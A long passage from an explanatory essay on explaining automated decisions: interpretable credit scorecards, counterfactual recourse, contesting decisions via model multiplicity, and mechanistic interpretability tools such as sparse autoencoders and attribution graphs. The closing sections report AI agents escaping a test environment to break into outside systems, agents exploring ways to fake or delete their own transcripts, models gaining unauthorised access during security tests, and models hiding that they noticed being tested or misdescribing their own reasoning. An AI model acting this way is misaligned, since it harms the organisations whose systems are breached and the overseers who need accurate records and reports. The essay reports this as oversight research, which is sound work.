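Curves recover much of what a straight-line model loses. Elo ratings imply that LightGBM would still beat the EBM about 71% of the time and Kumo-Tabular would beat it about 98%. But Elo ignores the size of each win, and LightGBM's lead over the EBM is modest. On average, the EBM was 21% behind the best method on each dataset, LightGBM 17% and Kumo-Tabular 4%. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) could fairly call the EBM competitive with boosted trees, but the new pretrained models are well ahead of both.

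Rudin would reply that these benchmarks keep the data fixed. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models then exposed false assumptions and problems in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly. This is an advantage of readable models, but a developer could also use one to clean up the data and then train a complex model on the result.

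Pretraining may help readable models too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model in one pass.

Another compromise keeps the scorecard and adds a correction from boosted trees. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) tried this on Taiwanese credit data in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. They got an AUC of 0.776, which was 0.057 above logistic regression alone and about the same as boosted trees alone. But by their measure, the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of the people in the test data.

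They also used East African survey data to predict who had a bank account. The mostly opaque category included more rural than urban people, by 18 percentage points, and more people with little schooling, by 32 points. These gaps may come partly from the measure, which divides the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction, so people with a low probability tend to look opaque. Even so, a lender should check whether a hybrid gives some groups less readable decisions than others.

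Rudin proposes a law that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Given the 2026 figures, many lenders could probably avoid the ban by citing a small gap in accuracy. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This looks more useful, because a regulator could see how much accuracy the added complexity provides.

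### What each overseer stands to gain

If a lender uses a readable model, the model is itself the explanation, so an applicant doesn't have to wonder whether the two match. The lender may still choose which factors to name in a refusal notice, but anyone with the points table can check that choice.

A case reviewer can see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could see which factors the model uses, they would know to consider the seriousness of the crime separately.

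An auditor can check a readable model directly for a factor that the law forbids. The news organisation ProPublica had to study COMPAS from outside, so it fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race, even though ProPublica's model did. Reading COMPAS would show whether it does, but an auditor would still need data to find out whether a permitted factor was a proxy for race.

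Developers can spot mistakes in a simple model by reading its rules. If the invented scorecard gave 8 points for 90% utilisation and 15 for 95%, somebody reading the table would probably ask why. The same mistake could go unnoticed for years in a model with thousands of interacting trees.

### The case for complex models

Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies can make more money from secret ones. Vendors of complex models say that readable ones also hurt borrowers. Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells machine-learning models to lenders, argues that a less accurate model leads lenders either to lend to people who can't repay or to refuse people who could. Zest AI claims that switching to its models has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by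 40% without increasing the risk of default. That figure is the company's own, but the paper is right that a crude model can harm creditworthy applicants, and being able to understand why they were refused doesn't undo that harm.

Zest AI also says that Rudin's argument about imitations doesn't apply to its methods. LIME, which Zest AI rejects, fits simple models to approximate the complex one and then explains the simple ones. Zest AI's tools calculate Shapley values from the lender's actual model. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting reasons match what the model did.

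As evidence, Zest AI describes a test with an imaginary borrower. The model gives her a 58% risk of default, and the main stated reason is recent delinquencies. Zest AI then replaces her delinquency figures with those of approved borrowers and reruns the model. The stated reason passes the test if her risk falls, say to 27%, and delinquencies drop off the list of main reasons. On a real lending model, replacing the figures behind "credit utilisation" improved scores by 24% on average. The test shows that the stated reasons affected the score, but it is weaker evidence that they were the main ones, since improving almost any weak figure would improve the score.

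Zest AI is right that lenders have to calculate reasons even from simple models. The main reason from the invented scorecard changed with the comparison group, and a lender who could read the scorecard would still have to choose that group.

### Readable in form only

Zest AI's best objection is that even "simple" lending models use a few dozen factors, many of which are ratios built from several other figures. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". The Duke entry had 23 factors, far more than the seven or so that Rudin says people can handle, although sorting them into ten groups helps. One factor, the external risk estimate, was itself calculated elsewhere, as its name suggests. An applicant could see how many points it added to or took from her score but could not check the estimate itself.

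Traditional scorecards can have the same problem. As Kanziga and colleagues explain, developers often replace a raw figure with its "weight of evidence". For each band of a factor, this is

ln(share of all repaying borrowers in the band ÷ share of all defaulters in the band).

Suppose the band that includes 90% utilisation contains 5% of the borrowers who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted. The model then receives ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39. The applicant would recognise 90% as a mistake, but she could not interpret −1.39 unless the lender translated it back.

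A careful developer can avoid these problems with a short model and familiar inputs. The view then depends on the empirical claim that reading a model helps a person judge whether a particular output is right. Rudin gives good reasons to think that a reader will know what the model did, but knowing that the scorecard correctly added up to 48 didn't reveal the false card limit. Readers may also see more in a model than is there. Many of the 200 participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) did so when they were shown explanations of transparent models. Only experiments can establish whether people who read a model catch more of its errors.

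## The contestation view: people need grounds for showing a decision was wrong

On the contestation view, a good explanation gives a person evidence that a decision against her was wrong, and somebody then has a duty to answer that evidence. She doesn't need to understand the whole model. A readable model may help her understand the decision, but that isn't enough if she still can't show it was wrong.

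Much of the research behind this view grew out of a simpler idea, which is to tell people what would have changed the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that it would have approved her at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest possible, that would have changed the decision if everything else about the person stayed the same. The example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who recommended such explanations because a lender can give them without revealing how its model works. They thought that several different counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one.

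They wanted counterfactuals to help a person understand the decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what to change before she applies again. Researchers have worked mostly on the last of these. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave it a precise form. They define recourse as a person's ability to get the result she wants from a fixed model by changing things that she can actually change. If her data are *x*, they look for the change *a* that solves this problem:

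minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*).

Here *f* is the lender's model and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes she can make. She can't become younger, for example, or hold half a credit card. The cost could be the most percentiles she would have to move on any one factor.

Suppose an applicant scores 48 points on the invented scorecard, 12 short of the pass mark. Her file is accurate, and she owes $8,100 on a card with a $9,000 limit. If she pays off $5,400, her utilisation falls to 30%, her points for it rise from 8 to 22, and her total becomes 62. She could also pass without paying down the debt, but only by earning the maximum for both length of history (8 more points) and recent inquiries (4 more), which might take years. Ustun and colleagues call a list of options like this a "flipset" and suggest adding one to adverse action notices.

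Some people have no options. Another applicant has 10 points for her payment record and 4 for length of history, and she can't improve either this year. Even with full marks on the other two factors, she would reach only 54, so seeing the lender's entire scorecard would not give her a way to get the loan.

For models that add up weighted factors, the method can prove that a person has no way to get approved, which makes it useful to auditors and developers. Ustun and colleagues tried it on data about 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several versions of a model with similar accuracy and found that some versions gave everybody a way to get approved, while others did not. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A developer could replace it with one that records whether the person has defaulted recently. In another experiment, they left everyone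 under 35 out of the training data. The typical young adult then had to move at least one factor by 66 percentiles to get approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argued that this kind of advice depends on assumptions people rarely notice. One is that a person can change one input without changing the others. Suppose a lender looks at income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant that she needs to earn more. If she moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job goes back to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a pay rise, she may need a smaller increase than the lender told her, because her time in the job will have grown too.

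The smallest change is also hard to identify. To compare dollars with years, the software needs an exchange rate, which it usually takes from the spread of values in the training data. One lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job, while another might use $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither rate is based on how hard the changes would be for her.

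Following the advice may hurt her in other ways. For example, she might stay in a job to lengthen her record there and give up better health insurance elsewhere. The advice may also be out of date by the time she has followed it, because lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual for a set period.

Even if the model stays fixed, steady progress may not help an applicant. People with two to four years in a job might score higher than people with five, so an applicant who overshoots the target would do worse. Some of the options that software finds are odd. In one of Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the changes listed for a 28-year-old included letting credit utilisation rise from 35.89% to 36.63%.

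Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applicants, so a letter that explains how to qualify for a high-interest loan may not help someone who wants a lower rate. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender chooses which loan to explain, and could choose the one that earns it the most. They think lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate their explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty to explain in the applicant's best interests.

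Most of these problems matter less to someone who thinks the decision was wrong, since she isn't planning to change anything. But one of the criticisms matters more to her. If a refusal depended largely on something she can't change, such as her race, a counterfactual that mentions only changeable factors will hide that, and she may even conclude that the refusal was her own fault. A list of principal reasons is better in this respect, because the lender has to include the factors that counted most against her, whether or not she can change them.

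### Accepting a decision and disputing it

Suppose two people get the same letter, which says the lender would have approved them if their utilisation had been 30% instead of 90%. One of them really is at 90% and can treat the letter as advice. The other is the applicant with the mistyped card limit. For her, the letter is nearly proof that the refusal was a mistake, and she only has to add her card agreement and a statement.

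A counterfactual can be useful for contestation as well as recourse, and Wachter and colleagues intended it to be. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person without telling her which ones mattered, and she can use a counterfactual to see where to look. But in their example of a successful challenge, the data were wrong. They don't explain what a person must show if the data are right and she thinks the model has misjudged her.

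According to Freiesleben and colleagues, seeking recourse means assuming the lender was right that the applicant would not have repaid, so she has to become someone who would. Contesting the decision means assuming she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change.

They use two standards for judging whether a decision was right, both based on the lender's own aims, regardless of whether those aims are fair. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the lender cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay. Let *y* = 1 if she would and *y* = 0 if she wouldn't, and let 1 also stand for approval. Then the normatively correct decision is *y*.

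Nobody can observe *y* when she applies. The lender has to go by *p*(*x*), the probability that a person with her true data *x* will repay, and by a cut-off τ that reflects how much risk it is willing to take. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from these two numbers:

*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the lender wants at least an 80% chance of repayment, and 70% of people with this applicant's data repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct, but it is also normatively wrong if she is one of the 70% who would repay.

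The lender doesn't know *p*(*x*) either. It estimates *p*(*x*) by applying a model to the data on file, which may be inaccurate. The actual decision can therefore be wrong because of the model, the data, or both.

From these definitions they build four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds at the top.

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would repay | Overlooked facts about her |
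| Epistemic contestability | Her true data justify approval | Wrong input values; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some set of data close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some set of data close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

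Only the top two levels concern the decision she received. Most models make a mistake on some case close to any given applicant's, so the bottom two levels give the lender little reason to change its decision.

### Why an explanation shows only an error nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues test whether an applicant could do better than this by combining an explanation with common sense. They examine three common explanation methods and give each one the best possible chance by assuming that the applicant's intuition is correct.

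The first intuition is that two very similar people should get the same decision. This is usually reasonable, though there are exceptions, since a lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently. For one applicant in a well-known set of German credit data, a model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. This is excellent advice for recourse, since she can ask for 38 more. She could also use it in a complaint to show that the model gives different answers to two almost identical applications. One of those answers must be wrong, but it may be the approval.

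One of their counterexamples, with a figure slightly adjusted, shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender knows only one score for each person, between 0 and 1, and the score happens to equal the person's true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is above 0.5, but its model doubles every score below 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender refuses her. She finds out that it would have approved someone at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52, and complains that the difference between them is trivial. She is right that the lender should treat them alike, but it should refuse them both because their true chances are below 0.5.

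LIME's simple approximation of the model around the applicant who asked for 1,344 gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for more improved her chances. This conflicts with the intuition that a larger loan shouldn't look safer than a smaller one, other things being equal. If the approximation is close enough to the real model, and the intuition is sound, then the model's estimates must be wrong for her or for some similar applicants. But a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. With a cut-off of 50%, an applicant whose real chance of repaying is 30% is correctly refused even if the model puts it at 40%.

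An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for people similar to the applicant. In one example, a small decision tree refuses everyone whose current account falls in the lowest categories and who wants a loan lasting more than 31.5 months. Suppose an experienced loan officer believes good savings are enough to justify a loan of that length. Ten people in the training data meet both the model's conditions for refusal and the officer's conditions for approval. If the officer's rule is sound, the model is wrong about those ten people, though not necessarily about the applicant.

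Here their conclusion seems too pessimistic. If the applicant herself has the savings, and savings really are sufficient grounds for approval, then the refusal is wrong and she doesn't need the Anchor to prove it. This doesn't apply to their counterexample, which uses a person who falls just outside the rule's conditions. The main difficulty is that few rules of thumb are so reliable. Large debts or an unstable job may outweigh good savings, just as they may outweigh a high salary.

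The German examples also illustrate such conflicts without showing how common they are. The first two came from a deliberately overgrown decision tree that was right 68% of the time. A lender that approved everybody would have been right slightly more often, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that does bear on the applicant's own case. Their most original suggestion is to ask what other models would have decided.

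Developers make many choices when they train a model, some of them arbitrary, such as which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses contradict one another.

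Suppose a lender trains ten equally good models, and seven refuse the applicant while three approve her. Only one of these answers can be epistemically correct. If it is approval, seven of the models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, three are. Either way at least three in ten are wrong, so the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is

min(7/10, 3/10) = 0.3.

In other words, if the lender had picked at random from the models its process could produce, the estimated chance of picking one that misjudged her would have been at least 30%.

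The estimate depends on three assumptions. First, the data about her must be correct. If somebody has mistyped her card limit, all ten models may refuse her, and the estimate will be zero even though the refusal is wrong. Second, the lender's model and the ten comparison models must be random draws from the same selection process, chosen without regard to her data. Otherwise either side could keep looking until it found models that gave the result it wanted. Third, the lender must have no good reason to think its model is better than the others.

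Ten models are also a small sample. Three approvals out of ten could be luck, and the method tends to underestimate the bound. If the process approved and refused equally often in the long run, the true bound would be 0.5, but samples of ten would give about 0.38 on average.

Definitions of "equally good" also differ. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) counts every model of a given type whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer to count models that come from the same selection process, because these also reflect the same background knowledge. The choice of definition can change the answer, since a wide margin lets in worse models, which will probably disagree more often. Under either definition, a lender usually can't list every qualifying model. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive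 Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers often sample from the set instead, or search it for models with some useful property. An auditor might well search for a fairer model, but needs a random sample to get an unbiased estimate of error.

The same paper uses a different measure, self-consistency, which is the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. With seven refusals and three approvals, it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If all the models agreed, it would be 1.

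Disagreement among the models is a good reason for someone to look at her case again, but it will rarely be enough to settle it. A bound of 0.3 can't show that the refusal was probably wrong, because the bound can never rise above 0.5. It would also be 0.3 if seven models had approved her and three had refused, although she would then have a much better case. It also doesn't show why the models disagree. Their estimates may all be very close to the cut-off, which suggests that she is a borderline applicant, or they may be far apart, which suggests that the models have learned little about people like her.

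### Wrong inputs and overlooked facts

She has much firmer grounds if the data were wrong and she can prove that correcting them reverses the result. Finding the error is hard, because she usually sees only what she entered herself. The lender's file may also contain a job she has left, a duplicate of one of her loans, or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to disclose the data as well as offer what-if access.

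Sometimes the file is accurate and the model is sound, but neither includes a fact that would change the decision. If a professor accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce handwritten notes and early drafts, and the professor will take them into account. A scoring model can't consider evidence outside its inputs. Suppose again that a lender wants an 80% chance of repayment and that 70% of people with an applicant's data repay, so the lender refuses her. But the applicant has just signed a contract for a permanent job, and among people with her data and such a contract, 90% repay. The refusal was right on the lender's data but wrong given the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues call facts like the contract *overruling evidence*, and they appeal to an old principle in philosophy that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

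They also offer a proof that, with the best possible models, using more information never leads to more wrong decisions on average. As stated, this holds only for a cut-off of 50%. A lender with a cut-off of 80% effectively treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a mistaken refusal. Extra information could lead it to make more mistakes, but they would be cheaper ones, and the overall cost would not rise. The principle still holds with this correction, but it gives applicants a slightly weaker guarantee.

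The lender probably has no model that includes job contracts, so the applicant has to persuade somebody that her contract makes enough of a difference. The reviewer also has to consider that people tend to submit only the evidence that helps them. Some people who would repay have no evidence to submit. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a borrower who will repay only because she is going to win the lottery.

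### What intuition can still do

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives the fullest statement of the idea that explanations and intuition work together. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a model to a judgement about whether its decisions are justified. They find this unsatisfying because machine learning is valuable partly for discovering patterns that defy intuition, so a rule that looks absurd may be right. They therefore want organisations to explain how they developed the model as well as how it works. This information would also help with the disagreement estimate, since an outsider can't tell whether ten models came from the same process without knowing what it was.

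Still, intuition can put more pressure on a lender than the four levels suggest. The woman in the earlier example would have got her loan if she had asked for 38 more. If the lender agrees that a larger loan is never safer, it can't defend both refusing her and approving the larger loan. Either the refusal was wrong, or the model would have approved a loan it should have refused. The applicant hasn't shown which, but she has given the lender an inconsistency to explain.

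*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. This seems the right way to reconcile the two positions. An explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition should often be enough to start a review, even though it can't decide the outcome.

### Would disagreement lead to arbitrary appeals?

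A lender may reply that if disagreement among models counts as evidence, almost anyone refused near the cut-off can appeal. Only refused applicants will do so, so every successful appeal will add a loan and the lender will take more risk than it intended. Any cut-off will also separate some people who are nearly identical, and some philosophers doubt that the refused applicant has a grievance at all. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, unless the person has some other right that makes arbitrariness matter.

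Random sampling addresses much of the practical worry, because applicants don't choose the models. The lender can also decide in advance how much disagreement earns a review. If it sets the level at 0.3, a refused applicant gets a review when at least three models in ten approve the application. The reviewer may still confirm the refusal. The lender could also review doubtful approvals, so that reviews don't only turn refusals into approvals. Training extra models costs money, and each would have to meet the same fairness standards as the original, but a developer who compares several candidates before choosing one has already done part of this work.

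*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a medical paper, recommends handing unstable cases to people, but it is uncertain whether this makes the final decisions less arbitrary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that earlier research generally did not test whether disagreement between models carries over to human decision-makers. A loan officer who sees only one model's score may follow it. If she also saw how the ten models split, she would at least know that the score is a weak guide in this case.

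Creel and Hellman's argument is harder to answer when only one loan is at stake. But if many lenders rely on the same score, one arbitrary choice could shut a person out of all of them. Lenders also claim to refuse people for good reasons. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved her. Even if the lender has done her no wrong, it can't honestly tell her that the evidence required it to refuse.

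### Would access to the model invite gaming?

Letting applicants run the model is riskier for lenders. Ustun and colleagues mention an effort in Germany to reverse-engineer the credit score of Schufa, a credit bureau, by collecting data from many people. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender that offers many counterfactuals, or a tool for exploring them, may reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model.

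This could happen quickly with a simple model. Suppose the invented scorecard has five bands for each of its four factors, and each query returns the total score. Somebody could query one file, then change one factor at a time to each of its other four bands. After these 17 queries, they could predict anyone's score, and a fraudster could use this to design an application that would pass.

But a person contesting a decision needs only one query, not 17. She can run the model with the corrected figure and get back a yes or a no. The people who want to try many combinations are mainly those looking for advice, so the risk comes more from recourse than from contestation. The lender could also require documents for any value she changes, which would make it much harder to test invented ones.

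Several proposals include such limits. Freiesleben and colleagues would give access only to a limited set of relevant inputs, and Wachter and colleagues expect a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals, to protect trade secrets and discourage gaming. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a right to test a decision with changed inputs without seeing the model's internals. In high-risk areas, licensed representatives would do the testing. Stewart defends this right mainly as a matter of procedural fairness, arguing that people affected by a decision deserve a chance to present evidence. They would also decide what to test, which would give them more control than an explanation whose contents the organisation chooses.

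The lender would also have to keep a copy of the model it used at the time. Otherwise a later version might approve her for reasons unrelated to her correction, and neither side could tell whether the original decision was wrong.

### Disputes that this account leaves out

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the same thing, since a lender makes money from people who repay. They accept that many real disputes are more hostile, and they leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate in those cases. European data protection law includes a right to contest automated decisions, but that right doesn't ensure that a reluctant lender will search its files for evidence against itself.

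They also leave out decisions that are accurate but unfair. If a protected characteristic helps to predict default, a model that uses it may refuse an applicant correctly by the lender's standards and still discriminate against her. Correcting her data wouldn't help, and ten models trained the same way might all refuse her. To challenge the decision, she or an auditor would have to find out what the model relied on.

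## The mechanistic view: understand what happens inside the model

When a model may be discriminating, somebody has to find out what it relied on. On the mechanistic view, the surest way is to examine the model's computation, because its answers and its explanations of them can both mislead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines this research, called mechanistic interpretability, as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper cites a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, where a programmer has only the machine-readable version and must work out what it does.

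Much of this research concerns large language models, which generate text. In this work, the overseer is usually the developer or an outside evaluator, and the decision being overseen may be an AI agent's choice to run a command on somebody's computer.

### Why outputs and written reasoning may mislead

An overseer can test a model's behaviour by giving it thousands of inputs and reading the outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety measures based on behaviour can miss sophisticated failures. Their example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Such a model could pass every test its developers thought of.

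Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this chain of thought. But it often misrepresents what the model did, and it may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as AI develops.

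An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to investigate a model from text alone. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, which spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked into ways to fake, edit or delete those transcripts, and METR found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. METR couldn't run the model to question it. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

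The incident is weaker evidence for the mechanistic view than it first appears. OpenAI said its current monitor for written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, reading the agents' text would have been enough to stop them. The case for looking inside the model is stronger in the investigation afterwards, when nobody could be sure the text was complete or genuine.

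### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Like the weights, the raw activations mean nothing to a reader.

Early researchers inspected neurons, the units that produce these numbers, one at a time. They found a few that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Most neurons are harder to interpret, and one may respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) says this is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

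Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of such patterns and describes each list of activations *a* as a sum of a few of them:

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a baseline, each *d* is a pattern of fixed length, and each *f* is zero or a positive number that gives the strength of that pattern. If *â* stands for the sum on the right, the tool learns its dictionary by making this as small as possible:

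‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, which keeps the description short.

An example with two neurons shows what the penalty does. Suppose their activations are 3 and 4, and the dictionary has three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The tool can describe the activations exactly, either as 3 of the first pattern plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty makes the tool choose the second. This is often sensible, since most concepts are irrelevant to most text, but it is an assumption. If the model was really combining the first two concepts, the tool would report the wrong one, and the error wouldn't show up in the reconstruction, which would still be perfect.

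Features do not come with labels, so researchers look at passages of text where a feature is active and write a label that fits them. A dictionary can contain millions of features, too many to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write and score the labels.

### Linking features to an answer

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affected the answer, because a model may represent a fact without using it. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, presents a method for finding out how features produce an answer. The method draws an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output.

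Researchers first train a replacement model. The main components of a language model are those that process the information at each token and attention layers, which move information between tokens. The replacement model imitates the first kind but uses features in place of neurons. Lindsey and colleagues' version has 30 million features.

Next they run a single prompt. The imitation is never exact, so they add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the two models. They copy the attention patterns from the original and hold them fixed. The direct influence of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

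influence = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection between them

The influences on a feature add together. The full graph is enormous, so the researchers remove the parts that contributed little and group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model and watching the output. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and inserted "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that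 had only memorised the sentence would have no Texas step to replace.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The attribution graph shows two sets of features working in parallel, unlike the method most people learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

One set handles rough sizes. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give the answer 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

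The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. A person checking those steps would find no mistake, but they don't describe what the model did. The graph for this conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to do sums separately, developing whatever circuits worked.

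The researchers also found the last-digit feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of citations, for example, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, so the answer was 1995. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses that feature to get the last digit.

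Someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right needs a calculator, and neither account of the method would help. The mechanism is more useful to a developer who wants to know where the model might fail. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59 but gets 32 + 54 right because there is nothing to carry. A model that relies on a rough estimate could miss either sum by ten if its estimate was far enough off. A developer who believed the model's own account might test only sums that involve carrying.

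This is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain them, and one crucial step in a task about opposites seemed to happen there. Researchers can't interpret the error nodes either. The experiments also change features fairly forcefully. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the team had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

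### Turning activations into text

Newer tools produce sentences instead of a graph. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Nobody has activations labeled with correct descriptions, so its developers generated approximate descriptions to train on. Activation oracles work similarly. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, they date from December 2025 and are language models that answer questions about their own activations. An investigator could ask one in plain English whether the model was treating a task as a test.

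A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser (*V*), turns a list of activations *a* into a passage of text. The second, the reconstructor (*R*), sees only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error:

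‖*a* − *R*(*V*(*a*))‖²

If the text leaves out something important about the activations, the reconstructor will usually do worse, so the verbaliser learns to include it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on three Claude models and found that the text grew more informative as training went on, for example by revealing a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. They also used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so, which a person reading only its answers would have missed.

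### What developers use these methods for

Looking inside a model can help developers find the cause of bad behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated models that became broadly misaligned after additional training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers compared a model before and after the training and picked out the features whose activity had changed most. They then generated many answers to find which of those features caused the behaviour. Narrowing the cause down to a few features gives a developer a better idea of which training data to look at.

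Developers also investigate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An overseer would worry less about a model that believed the targets were part of the simulation than about one that knew they were real and attacked anyway, but the two could leave very similar transcripts.

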